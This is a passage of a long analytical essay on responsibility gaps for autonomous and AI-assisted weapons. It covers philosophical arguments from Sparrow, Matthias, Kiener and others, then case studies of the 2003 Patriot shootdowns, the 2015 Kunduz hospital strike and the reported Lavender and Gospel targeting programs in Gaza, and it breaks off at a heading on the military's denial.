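He accepts that accidents happen in war and that some deaths have no culprit. He objects to weapons that, by their nature, typically make it impossible to find one. He counts anti-personnel mines among them, because nobody decides whom a mine will kill. This example is a problem for his argument, since most people would readily blame an officer who laid mines beside a village.

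Sparrow then considers who might be blamed, starting with the programmers. He would blame them if they had been negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes responsibility for that risk. A machine that learns from experience may also do things its programmers neither intended nor could predict. Sparrow compares blaming them for those actions to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

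Sparrow argues that punishing the commander, a more promising candidate for blame, becomes less fair the more the machine makes its own choices. Armies hold an officer responsible when a shell he ordered fired lands off target, and Sparrow accepts the same rule for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He thinks an aircraft that chooses its own targets is different, because the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it.

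The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow assumes that blame makes sense only where punishment does, and that punishment involves suffering. Docking a robot's wages or scrapping it would not be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that people took seriously, so that they would owe it something if it turned out to be innocent. Such a robot would be a moral person. Its death in battle would matter as much as a soldier's, so there would be no point in sending it in a soldier's place.

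Sparrow compares the aircraft to a child soldier. A child with a rifle makes decisions that the adults in charge do not control, yet understands too little to bear the blame. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to remain in the same position for the foreseeable future. An army could hold nobody responsible, which would be unjust to the dead, or it could decree that the commander answers for everything the aircraft does, which would risk unjustly punishing an officer for something the officer could not control.

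He later made a separate argument, based on respect, that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy combatants or even convey disrespect. A reply to him, *Robots and Respect* (2016), denies that autonomous weapons differ in this way from weapons that armies already accept. Simpson and Müller add that what counts as disrespectful depends partly on convention. Hardly anyone now thinks artillery is dishonourable, although gunners never see the people they kill.

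### Control and knowledge

The problem takes its name from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), published three years before Sparrow's article. Matthias starts from the same two conditions for blame that applied to the pilot and the analyst in the warehouse case. A person must have control, meaning a free choice between real alternatives, and must know the relevant facts.

With an ordinary machine, somebody usually meets both conditions. The maker states in the operating manual what the machine will do, and so passes control to the user. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is to blame, unless the candle exploded, in which case the maker is. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory disrupts this arrangement. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the building's traffic and one day strands an executive for half an hour, which costs a lot of money.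 The maker could not have predicted this, and nobody can attribute it to bad workmanship, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

A responsibility gap differs from bad luck such as a landslide, for which nobody is to blame, because someone would have been to blame if a human had done the machine's job, as when a human lift attendant leaves the executive waiting. Matthias thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up machines that create this gap, so people would have to face it. Sparrow, writing about weapons, concluded that armies should not use weapons that create it.

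Someone can lack either control or knowledge while having the other, and opacity takes away knowledge. An officer who can launch the aircraft or keep it on the ground controls the launch, however obscure the software is, but doesn't know what the launch will lead to. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two degrees of opacity. A system is opaque in practice if people could understand it but lack the training, or if it has too many parts for anyone to get through. It is opaque in principle if nobody, including its developers, can understand it. They think nearly all systems that learn from large datasets are opaque in both ways.

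Matthias had already pointed out that engineers cannot see what information is missing from a neural network. If a program is made of written rules, a reviewer can search for a rule against attacking people with their hands up and notice that nobody wrote one. A reviewer of a neural network can only test how it responds to pictures of people surrendering.

But a commander who cannot know why a system errs may still know how often it does. That can be enough for blame if the commander knows what share of the listed targets are wrong. Suppose a town has 4,000 buildings, of which 40 hold rockets. A program finds all 40 but also wrongly marks one in every hundred of the other 3,960, which adds about 40 more. About half the buildings on its list are therefore civilian. A commander who knew this and bombed the whole list without further checks would be reckless. If a briefing officer had told the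 commander only that the program was "99 per cent accurate", much of the blame would belong to the briefing officer.

A commander who has no figure at all cannot plead ignorance so easily, because they know they lack one. They can refuse to use the system or confine it to places where its errors would do little harm, such as an empty stretch of sea. Miller, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, similarly argues that the unpredictability of self-learning weapons need not rule out their use under some restricted conditions.

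### Blame for taking the risk

Some philosophers accept Sparrow's claim that responsibility requires control but ask what the commander controls. On a fairly strict definition, a person controls an outcome if some order they could give would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not happen without that order. A commander who tells an aircraft to patrol a region and attack enemy forces does not control whether it bombs a particular column, since in slightly different circumstances it might have bombed another one, or none. But the commander does control whether people in that region risk being bombed by it. They would face no such risk without the order, so the commander has to justify imposing it.

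This answers Sparrow's claim about control, but it also makes the commander responsible for taking the risk rather than for the deaths. Two commanders may send identical aircraft on identical missions, and only one of the aircraft may kill prisoners. If both commanders are responsible only for the risk they took, they deserve the same blame, which the relatives of the dead may find hard to accept. Still, people often judge other dangerous conduct this way. A drunk driver who gets home safely was as reckless as one who hits a child, even if the law punishes the second more severely.

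Simpson and Müller use Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and nobody doubts that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the children's killings. The children's partial independence does not excuse the adults, because it is negligent, or worse, to give a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it. It is likewise negligent to let a learner drive alone. If an army deploys a robot that is not competent to tell surrendering soldiers from fighting ones, its senior officers and the politicians above them are responsible for the result.

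This is a convincing reply to Sparrow's example, because arming a child is wrong from the outset. A well-tested weapon is a harder case, and here Simpson and Müller find a gap of their own. They start with the example of a bridge. Engineers build it to a required degree of reliability, the tolerance level, which specifies, for instance, the loads and floods it must withstand. If the bridge is marked for five tonnes and collapses under a seven-tonne lorry, the driver is to blame, and if it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are. But if a once-in-300-years flood sweeps the bridge away, and building for such a flood would have wasted resources, nobody is to blame for the deaths.

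A weapon's tolerance level would specify how reliably it must attack only combatants. Simpson and Müller give the example of a weapon that hits one non-combatant for every hundred combatants. If nobody could reasonably do better, nobody would deserve blame for those deaths, although the deaths would be tragic and the victims had a right not to be attacked. At a minimum, Simpson and Müller require the level to ensure that the enemy's civilians face less risk than they would from an all-human force, and that this risk is as low as is technologically feasible.

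The first condition compares the risks from whole military operations, so a weapon that halves the civilian deaths per strike still fails if the air force then carries out three times as many strikes. Proof is also difficult, because some failures can be judged against the tolerance level only in aggregate. Simpson and Müller give the example of a malaria drug that is allowed to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in a thousand. One hallucinating patient does not show whether the drug meets that limit. Similarly, an inquiry into a single family's death cannot establish whether the weapon that killed them performed as well as it should without reliable counts of civilian deaths from all the other strikes, which the armed force may not have kept.

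Their gap is narrower than Sparrow's, and he might accept it as part of his allowance for accidents. It also leaves an official who chose the tolerance level on behalf of people in another country who had no say in it, and who can be asked to defend why one in a hundred was good enough.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Even if nobody deserves the blame, someone might agree in advance to accept it, as Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022. According to Chomanski's *A Moral Bind?* (2023), they argue that armed forces may use an autonomous weapon only if a person has already accepted responsibility for what it might unforeseeably do. They call this a moral gambit, because the person hopes that nothing bad will happen but agrees to bear the blame if it does. They consider it permissible only for weapons that are not meant to kill, so by their own standard it does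 not justify using Sparrow's aircraft.

An officer who has personally accepted responsibility for an aircraft in advance has a motive to ask how the manufacturer tested it, and nobody has to work out afterwards who is responsible. But a signature cannot make anyone guilty. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend defaults, but has done nothing wrong. A court that imprisoned an officer for an unforeseeable killing, just because the officer had signed a form a year earlier, would be doing what Sparrow thought unfair.

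How freely the officer signed also matters, and Chomanski's reply to the proposal depends on how the institutions that would apply it work in practice. An air force can easily find a major who will sign if the alternative is a desk job, but it will be harder to find one who refuses after reading the test report and is still promoted.

*Can we Bridge AI’s responsibility gap at Will?* (2022) offers a more modest version, in which people can make themselves answerable, before or after the event, for harm that an AI system causes, rather than accepting blame and punishment. A defence minister who had no part in a strike could tell the relatives that the ministry will explain what happened and answer their questions, and nobody would have to pretend that the minister was guilty.

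### Answerable without being at fault

Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility* and argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsible people. He too means answerability. In his view, it is enough that a person caused a harm and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they were not at fault. His model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to call it bad luck and drive on. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care, though "I did my best, but I failed" may be enough.

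When an autonomous vehicle kills someone, many people may be in the driver's position. Engineers wrote the control software, testers simulated rare situations, compliance officers checked it against the standards, and designers decided which warnings the user would see. The list for the warehouse strike would be similar but would also include the people who approved it. Kiener sees the practical difficulty as dealing with so many answerable people. That resembles the problem of many hands, and a family may learn very little from thirty letters saying "I did my best".

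Whether this refutes Sparrow depends on why he thought someone had to be responsible. He said that relatives are entitled to an answer and that the dead are owed respect, and answerable people can largely meet both claims. But he also wanted war crimes to be punishable. Someone who is answerable without being at fault can avoid blame by showing that they took due care, so the many answerable people Kiener identifies can testify and apologize, but they do not necessarily include anyone who can be prosecuted. Sparrow and Kiener can both be right about the same death if many people owe the family an explanation but none of them can be punished.

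Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, conclude that the problem lies in how people think about responsibility, not in any advanced technology. The disagreement between Sparrow and Kiener partly supports this conclusion, because much of it comes from using one word for two things. But even with a better vocabulary, there would still be deaths for which nobody is to blame, and the number of those deaths depends on the weapon.

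### Human control and human command

Campaigners and diplomats have tried to prevent responsibility gaps by demanding meaningful human control, under which people understand, can influence and can answer for what a system does. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven turned this slogan into a theory with two conditions. The "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people, for example by stopping its attack when the enemy surrenders. The "tracing" condition requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one of its designers or operators who understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and who recognises that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects.

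The tracing condition is demanding because the same person must both understand the system and accept responsibility for its effects. A colonel may accept responsibility for a strike without knowing how the program fails at night, while an engineer at the manufacturer may know exactly how it fails but regard the consequences as a matter for the customer. If no one else is involved, the system is not under meaningful human control, even though the two together meet both requirements. To satisfy the condition, the air force would have to train the colonel, or bring in the engineer and explain what is at stake.

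How much the colonel would have to understand is as unclear here as in Leo's encyclical. Wood and Rebera argue that soldiers can use opaque systems responsibly if they have good character, well-trained judgement and a minimum knowledge of how the system works. Good judgement helps an officer notice when something looks wrong, but it can't help if a program has misidentified a school as a barracks and shows the officer only a coordinate.

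Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that control is the wrong goal for armed forces because it assumes machines with little autonomy and humans who micromanage them, and gives up much of the military advantage. They propose building on mission command, a philosophy that goes back to the Prussian army and that NATO has adopted. Under this approach, a commander sets out an operation's purpose, intended result and acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to work out how to carry it out. The Australian doctrine they draw on gives a commander responsibility, authority and accountability. It defines control more narrowly, as authority over part of what other organisations do.

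The proposal matches how armies work, since no general controls each rifle. But mission command relies on qualities of human subordinates. When a general delegates a decision to a lieutenant, the lieutenant becomes responsible for it too, and can refuse an unlawful order and stand trial. A machine given the same decision takes on no responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. For several principles of mission command, they answer "Yes and No" to whether a machine can satisfy them.

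Command determines who must answer for a death, and tracing tests whether it is fair to hold that person responsible. A commander who sets the purpose and the acceptable risk for fifty autonomous aircraft is clearly in command of them. Whether Sparrow's complaint about unfairness applies depends on whether anyone told the commander, in terms the commander could use, how those aircraft are likely to go wrong.

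### When a person approves each target

Sparrow's argument is about weapons that select their own targets, whereas most of the software now in the chain only recommends them. The manager of the U.S. Army's robot programme had insisted to Sparrow that a human would approve every use of lethal force, and Sparrow accepted that such a rule would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term. He doubted that the rule would last, because combat was becoming too fast for human reactions, an enemy could jam the link between the weapon and its operator, and a country that required approval would be at a disadvantage against one that did not.

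Sparrow also noticed that human approval might not be enough to make someone responsible. He described a fighter pilot whose display shows moving icons, each marked by an AI as friend or foe. The pilot relies on these icons to decide whether to fire. Sparrow asked whether the pilot is still responsible if an icon is wrong.

The pilot has the control that Sparrow's commander lacked, since nothing happens until the pilot fires. It is less clear whether the pilot knows enough to be blamed, which depends on what else the pilot can see. Wood and Rebera describe security staff whose software flags an unarmed man as a threat, an error nobody could have foreseen. A staff member watches the video and sees that he has no weapon, and the man is left alone. The human check worked because the video didn't depend on the software's verdict. Wood and Rebera also warn that a human in the loop may be unable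 to intervene when it matters.

In the warehouse case, an officer who had photographs of the house and did not look at them deserves blame. An officer who had no photographs and approved the strike anyway deserves some of the blame, and how much depends on how easy it was to refuse. Much of the rest belongs to whoever set up a procedure in which officers approve strikes without photographs. If the officer checked everything available and was still wrong, there may be nobody to blame, but commanders who relied on human analysts have also made reasonable mistakes.

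Sparrow's argument therefore applies only in part. It does not show that human approval leaves a gap in responsibility, because people can be blamed for choosing to approve a strike blindly. But while an analyst who carelessly listed the warehouse as a rocket store would be at fault, nobody may be at fault if a program makes the same mistake after competent people have built and tested it. An army that replaces analysts with software could make fewer mistakes, yet have nobody to blame for a larger share of them.

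According to *Uncovering the gap*, responsibility gaps come down either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether a group can be responsible as a group. For decision support, many hands is the better description, since every link in the chain still has a person near it. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that the most pressing danger is that commanders may use these systems as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement. On that view, talk of a gap can do harm by giving an excuse to an officer who could have looked at the photographs.

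### Moral crumple zones

The opposite mistake is to blame the officer for everything. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish named this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the human operator of an automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and its makers. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms for emergency services, warns that without explicit rules on who is accountable for what, blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system.

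The officer who approves targets fits this role easily, because the approval came last and carries the officer's name. Longo describes how this can happen without any bad intention. An organisation turns a principle such as human control into a procedure, which reaches the operator as an on-screen prompt to confirm. The operator keeps the formal responsibility but may lose any practical chance to interrupt or disagree.

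The same strike can create both a responsibility gap and a moral crumple zone. Investigators who find nobody clearly at fault are under pressure to name someone, and they can find a name in the log. Sparrow saw this danger for the commander, but it is greater for a junior officer, who did not choose the system and may not be allowed to switch it off.

Before blaming the person who pressed the button, an inquiry should ask both what that person could have checked and what happened to colleagues who refused. If an officer reported that the photographs were missing and a superior told her to carry on, the superior is more to blame than she is.

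## Two earlier inquiries: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Kunduz hospital strike of 2015

Earlier inquiries into wrongful deaths give a baseline for cases involving the current generation of AI. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft that they had mistaken for missiles. In 2015 an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and people made every identification that led to the strike. If nobody was properly held to account when a simple program or no program was involved, AI cannot fully explain the same failure today.

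### A Tornado that looked like a missile

A Patriot battery tracks objects in the sky by radar, classifies them by computer and fires interceptor missiles. Its job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that crews had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

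In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The findings of the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

The Patriot computer classified a track by comparing its flight profile and other characteristics with stored criteria. One characteristic was whether the object replied to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base without a working transponder met them. The Board thought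 the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The battery's crew saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal, got no reply and had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, so their automation bias was closer to following their training than to a lapse of their own.

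The crew could check very little. Their encrypted IFF signal, Mode 4, was working, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. Even with those codes, the crew might have received no reply, since the Board thought a power failure had probably disabled the Tornado's transponder. A view of the wider airspace would have helped more, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

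The Tornado's crew had no warning either. Ground staff had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches, but some power failures did not show up in the cockpit. The air force had a procedure for returning without IFF, but a crew who thought theirs was working had no reason to use it. Whoever planned the route home had not accounted for the position and range of the Patriot batteries.

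The Board listed eight contributory factors, and the defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The American investigation found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

That seems fair to the crew, who had a minute to act and followed their rules. But it does not settle whether anyone else was at fault. Somebody approved criteria broad enough to include a friendly jet, and somebody sent the battery into service without its communications equipment. The Board identified these as factors in the accident, but its published summary does not name the people who made the decisions or their offices. This is an ordinary case of the problem of many hands, involving a program whose rules anyone with access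 could read.

### The Navy jet

Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a U.S. Navy pilot, as he flew his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the official summary of the inquiry. One battery mistook the plane for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command centre, which also classified it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery did the same and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

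The reports had made everyone "increasingly confident" that they were all tracking the same hostile missile. They were tracking the same object, but agreement between two batteries is weak evidence of what an object is if both use the same classification software, because the software can make the same mistake twice. To catch the error, somebody would have needed information that did not depend on the software, such as the flight plans of returning aircraft.

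The military took more than 20 months to release the findings, and the summary did not explain how the operators had mistaken a plane for a faster missile. According to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the investigators also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the summary did not specify which ones. A Central Command spokeswoman said that "no disciplinary action was warranted". White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, agreed. "I personally do not hold these young men responsible," he told The Washington Post.

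The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence over the whole war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and with so many more sorties than missiles, even a very accurate classifier is dangerous. If the system had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles. Patriot crews fired on two friendly aircraft. The Board observed that an automatic operating mode, with operators trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for skies crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control.

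The Board also found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, and that this was unsurprising because many training exercises had shown the same weakness. It was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. That history makes it harder to blame the deaths on bad luck alone. The crews could not have known that a particular transponder was not working, but officials who had seen the exercise results knew that transponders often failed to identify friendly aircraft.

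### From the gunship's sensors to headquarters

In late September 2015 the Taliban captured Kunduz, a city of 300,000 people. American special forces and Afghan units fought their way back in and held a police compound. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran a trauma hospital in the city and, as the fighting worsened, sent the hospital's coordinates to American and Afghan commands. At least 35 people had received them by email before the strike, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016). The hospital had also been on the military's no-strike list for eleven months.

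On the night of 2 October, Afghan special forces planned to clear a former intelligence headquarters that they believed insurgents had occupied, and asked for American air support. The Americans sent an AC-130 gunship, which circles above its target and fires from its side. In *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation* (2015), General John Campbell, then the American commander in Afghanistan, describes what went wrong.

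The gunship had taken off 69 minutes early in response to an emergency, without the usual briefing or the list of protected sites. Before take-off, a headquarters had emailed files with the hospital's location to an officer on the aircraft, but they did not reach the officer until the day after the strike, and the headquarters had not checked that they had arrived. During the flight, the aircraft's electronics failed, cutting off video and email. Near Kunduz, the crew thought a missile had been fired at them and moved to an orbit about eight miles from the city, where the sensors were less accurate.

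The American ground commander sent the aircrew the correct coordinates through a controller, a soldier who directs aircraft by radio. Because of the distance, the sensors pointed at an empty field. The crew looked for a large building nearby and found the hospital. The navigator reported the mismatch and asked whether this compound was the target, and about 15 seconds later the controller said it was. Neither he nor the ground commander could see the compound, and they were relying on the Afghans' description.

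The crew saw nine people walking around the compound, and one crew member could not tell whether any of them were carrying anything. When the navigator reported the nine people, the controller replied at once that the Taliban held the compound and that the people there were therefore "hostile".

The crew had a good chance to discover the mistake when the aircraft moved back over the city. One of them entered the coordinates again, and this time the sensor found the right building, which he said looked like a county prison. The crew now had two possible targets about 400 metres apart, and asked for a description. The controller mentioned an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital roughly fitted this description, so the crew trusted the description over the coordinates.

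The aircrew also had doubts about their instructions. The controller had asked them to "soften the target" and to destroy "targets of all opportunity". One sensor operator told his colleagues that the controller was "being very vague", and the navigator suggested that they agree on what a target of opportunity was. Meanwhile the ground commander heard gunfire, concluded that the Afghan convoy was pinned down near its objective, and authorised the strike as self-defence. The convoy was actually about nine kilometres away and not under fire.

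In *Answers to MSF's Questions in Response to the U.S. Military Investigation* (2020), Brian Lee Cox, a former U.S. Army lawyer, considers the word "hostile" the most important cause of the disaster. It can refer to an act or intention that justifies self-defence, to a force that troops may attack on sight, or simply to the enemy. In his reading, the ground commander meant to protect the convoy, the controller used the word loosely, and the aircrew understood it as permission to attack. This helps explain why the aircrew fired on people who had done nothing threatening, but not why they were watching a hospital.

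Cox also points out that nobody above the ground commander had to approve the strike, because the controller cited self-defence. The Patriot crew had fired in self-defence too. A rule that lets soldiers protect themselves quickly has to leave out some checks, so a mistaken belief about an attack can do more damage than it would under ordinary targeting procedures.

One minute before firing, the crew sent the target's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram, the main American air base. Staff there had the hospital's coordinates and access to the no-strike list, but they did not plot the target's position or notice that it matched the hospital's.

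The gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m. At 2:19 an MSF official telephoned an American officer to say the hospital was under attack. An operations centre then asked the crew whether they were hitting the trauma centre to the south. The crew answered that all their fire was landing in and around the T-shaped building. Nobody on the call realised that the T-shaped building was the trauma centre. At 2:33 the officer who had taken MSF's call told the operations centre, "You're hitting the Trauma Center." The crew fired their last round at the hospital four minutes later.

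Cox quotes a sworn statement by an officer who was probably the head of that operations centre. The officer's first reaction was "to do nothing about the strike", because he did not know what was happening on the ground and gave the commander there the benefit of the doubt. Such trust lets a headquarters function, and an officer who interrupts a real act of self-defence may get soldiers killed. But by then he had a specific warning from people inside the building, and a few minutes' pause would have given someone time to check it.

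### Sixteen people and no trial

The aircrew watched the hospital for a total of 68 minutes before firing, then fired 211 rounds in just over half an hour. The investigators counted 30 dead and 37 wounded. According to Stars and Stripes' *16 military personnel punished for deadly hospital airstrike in Afghanistan* (2016), MSF later raised the number of dead to 42: 14 staff members, 24 patients and four caretakers. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* gives both death tolls and notes that the military relied mainly on MSF for its figures and had not verified them independently.

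Three generals from outside Afghanistan led the investigation. Their team interviewed more than 65 witnesses and collected over 3,000 pages of evidence. The investigators concluded that nobody involved had known the building was a hospital, but that the two commanders each "had a duty to know" and had the means to find out. They found that neither commander had distinguished between fighters and civilians. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leadership Failures at Many Levels*, they also thought it "unreasonable" for either commander to believe that the hospital, or even the intended building, was a lawful target.

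The investigation identified 16 people for possible discipline, including a general. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon disciplines 16 for deadly attack on Doctors Without Borders hospital* (2016) reports that one officer was suspended from command, seven people received letters of reprimand, six were sent to counselling and two had to retrain. Five of the 16 were ordered out of Afghanistan. None faced criminal charges. A reprimand can damage an officer's career, as Central Command argued, but that is a mild consequence for sharing responsibility for 42 deaths.

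U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016) explains the decision. Campbell concluded that some of those involved broke the law of armed conflict, but not that they had committed a war crime, a label "typically reserved for intentional acts". According to Courthouse News, John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called the supposed requirement of intent "flatly wrong" and the lack of prosecutions "inexplicable". Whatever the law requires, the military's own investigators described people who neglected a duty to check while they had the time and information to do so.

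Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) accused the American military of "gross negligence", The Washington Times (2015) reported. MSF objected mainly to the military investigating its own attack. Four days after the strike, MSF called for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, an independent body that examines alleged serious violations of the law of war. The *Initial MSF internal review* (2015) records that neither the American nor the Afghan government had agreed to the inquiry by November.

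MSF's criticism had some merit, because although Campbell had brought in investigators from outside his command, he could still approve or reject their conclusions. He accepted all their answers to the questions he had set them, but rejected several of their more general findings as unrelated to the immediate cause of the strike. The published version blacks out parts of those rejected findings, so outsiders cannot judge whether he was right to reject them.

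Doctors Without Borders (MSF) says it received a two-hour oral briefing the day before the military released its report in April 2016, but could read the report only once it was online. MSF responded with ten questions, including why nobody had called off the attack and why its own review had found that the strike lasted about an hour or more, compared with the American figure of 30 minutes. Four years later, Cox found no official public answers and published his own. He could not explain the difference in duration, though the American figure is based on the gunship's recordings.

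### The four questions

The public record identifies the decision-makers by role but not by name. In Kunduz, the ground commander requested the strike and the aircraft commander consented to it. Investigators knew who they were, but the military withheld their names for privacy and security reasons, so relatives can trace responsibility only to a position. For the Tornado, the Patriot crew made the last decision, but the choices that mattered most came earlier, when people set the classification criteria and sent out a battery without all its equipment. The published findings contain very little about those people.

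The two crews differed most in what they could have checked before firing. The Patriot crew had a minute and almost no independent information. The gunship's crew had over an hour, two buildings to compare and a radio that still worked, and they had noticed that the coordinates and the description did not agree. They could have sent headquarters the compound's position an hour earlier than they did and asked for it to be checked. No program had misled them, and they deserve more blame than the Patriot crew.

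The Kunduz strike is also much easier to reconstruct, because the gunship recorded its video and radio traffic. Investigators could follow the crew's doubts almost sentence by sentence, then ask the people concerned what they had meant. For the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board found that it often had too little data to establish the exact causes, and its full report is classified. Patriot's criteria were written rules rather than a neural network, so a better record might have shown why the F/A-18 met the criteria for a missile.

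Investigators of the Kunduz strike knew who had given the order, what they had been told and which rules they had broken, but the military chose administrative penalties instead of a trial. That was a decision by commanders about how to treat careless mistakes in battle, and no opaque software forced it on them. Officers can also lose a command over a misidentified aircraft. The Navy relieved the captain of the cruiser USS Gettysburg after the ship shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

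Besides disciplining 16 people over the Kunduz strike, the military apologised, made condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families, approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital, and retrained over 9,000 personnel. After the Tornado was lost, the RAF's investigators recommended research into how its transponders failed, and the head of Strike Command wanted a cockpit warning for every type of failure. These measures do more to prevent another accident than a prison sentence would, but relatives who believe a crime was committed still have no court in which to test that claim.

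Some of the changes made after Kunduz added automation. Crews now fly with the no-strike list loaded on the aircraft, so they no longer depend on receiving it by email after take-off. A simple program that compared the gunship's target with that list could have warned the staff at Bagram before the first round was fired, but the warning would have helped only if someone there was prepared to act on it.

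## Lists of human targets in Gaza: Lavender and the Gospel

According to Israeli intelligence officers, the army adopted a procedure in Gaza knowing that about one in ten of the people it marked to be killed would be the wrong person. The gunship crew over Kunduz, by contrast, did not know they were firing on a hospital.

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led fighters killed up to 1,200 people in southern Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, describes an order on air strikes that Israel's military leadership issued at 1 p.m. that day. In earlier wars the air force had concentrated on senior commanders, arms depots and rocket launchers. The order allowed mid-ranking officers to bomb the lowest-ranking fighters as well, including at home. The air force went through much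 of its database of vetted targets within days, and intelligence units had to find tens of thousands of junior fighters quickly.

### From phone data to a bombed house

Human Rights Watch (2024) describes three programs that the Israeli military used to find targets. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) lists buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender rates people by their suspected links to armed groups. "Where's Daddy?" is meant to show when a target is at a particular place. The most detailed account of how the military combined them is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. He interviewed six intelligence officers who had worked with these systems during the war. The military denies much of what they said.

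In their account, engineers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, an allied armed group. The program then looked for those members' characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. Its examples of such characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often, though many civilians also change phones and move during a war.

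Somebody then had to choose a threshold, the score above which a person became a potential target, and the length of the list depended on that choice. At its peak the list held about 37,000 people, or one resident in 62. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". He also said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the program started to pick out police officers and civil defence workers.

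At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, analysts checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For junior targets, officers only had to check that the person was male, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He spent about 20 seconds on each target, listening for a man's voice, and checked dozens a day.

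Officers next entered the names in a tracking system called Where's Daddy?, which alerted them when a marked man came home, usually at night when his family was there. Three of the officers said the air force used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save more expensive bombs. The military also limited how many civilians a strike could kill. Sources put the limit at 15 or 20 for a junior militant, whereas the army had previously allowed none. For strikes on battalion and brigade commanders, the military approved killing more than 100 civilians on several occasions, and about 300 in a strike on the brigade commander Ayman Nofal.

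The Gospel greatly increased the number of buildings the air force could attack. A former intelligence officer quoted by Longreads (2023) said it made a "mass assassination factory" possible. Ben Daniel (2026) writes in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that the army had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days by 10 November 2023. That is about 430 a day, and the total is more than twice that of the 51-day war in 2014.

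### The military's denial

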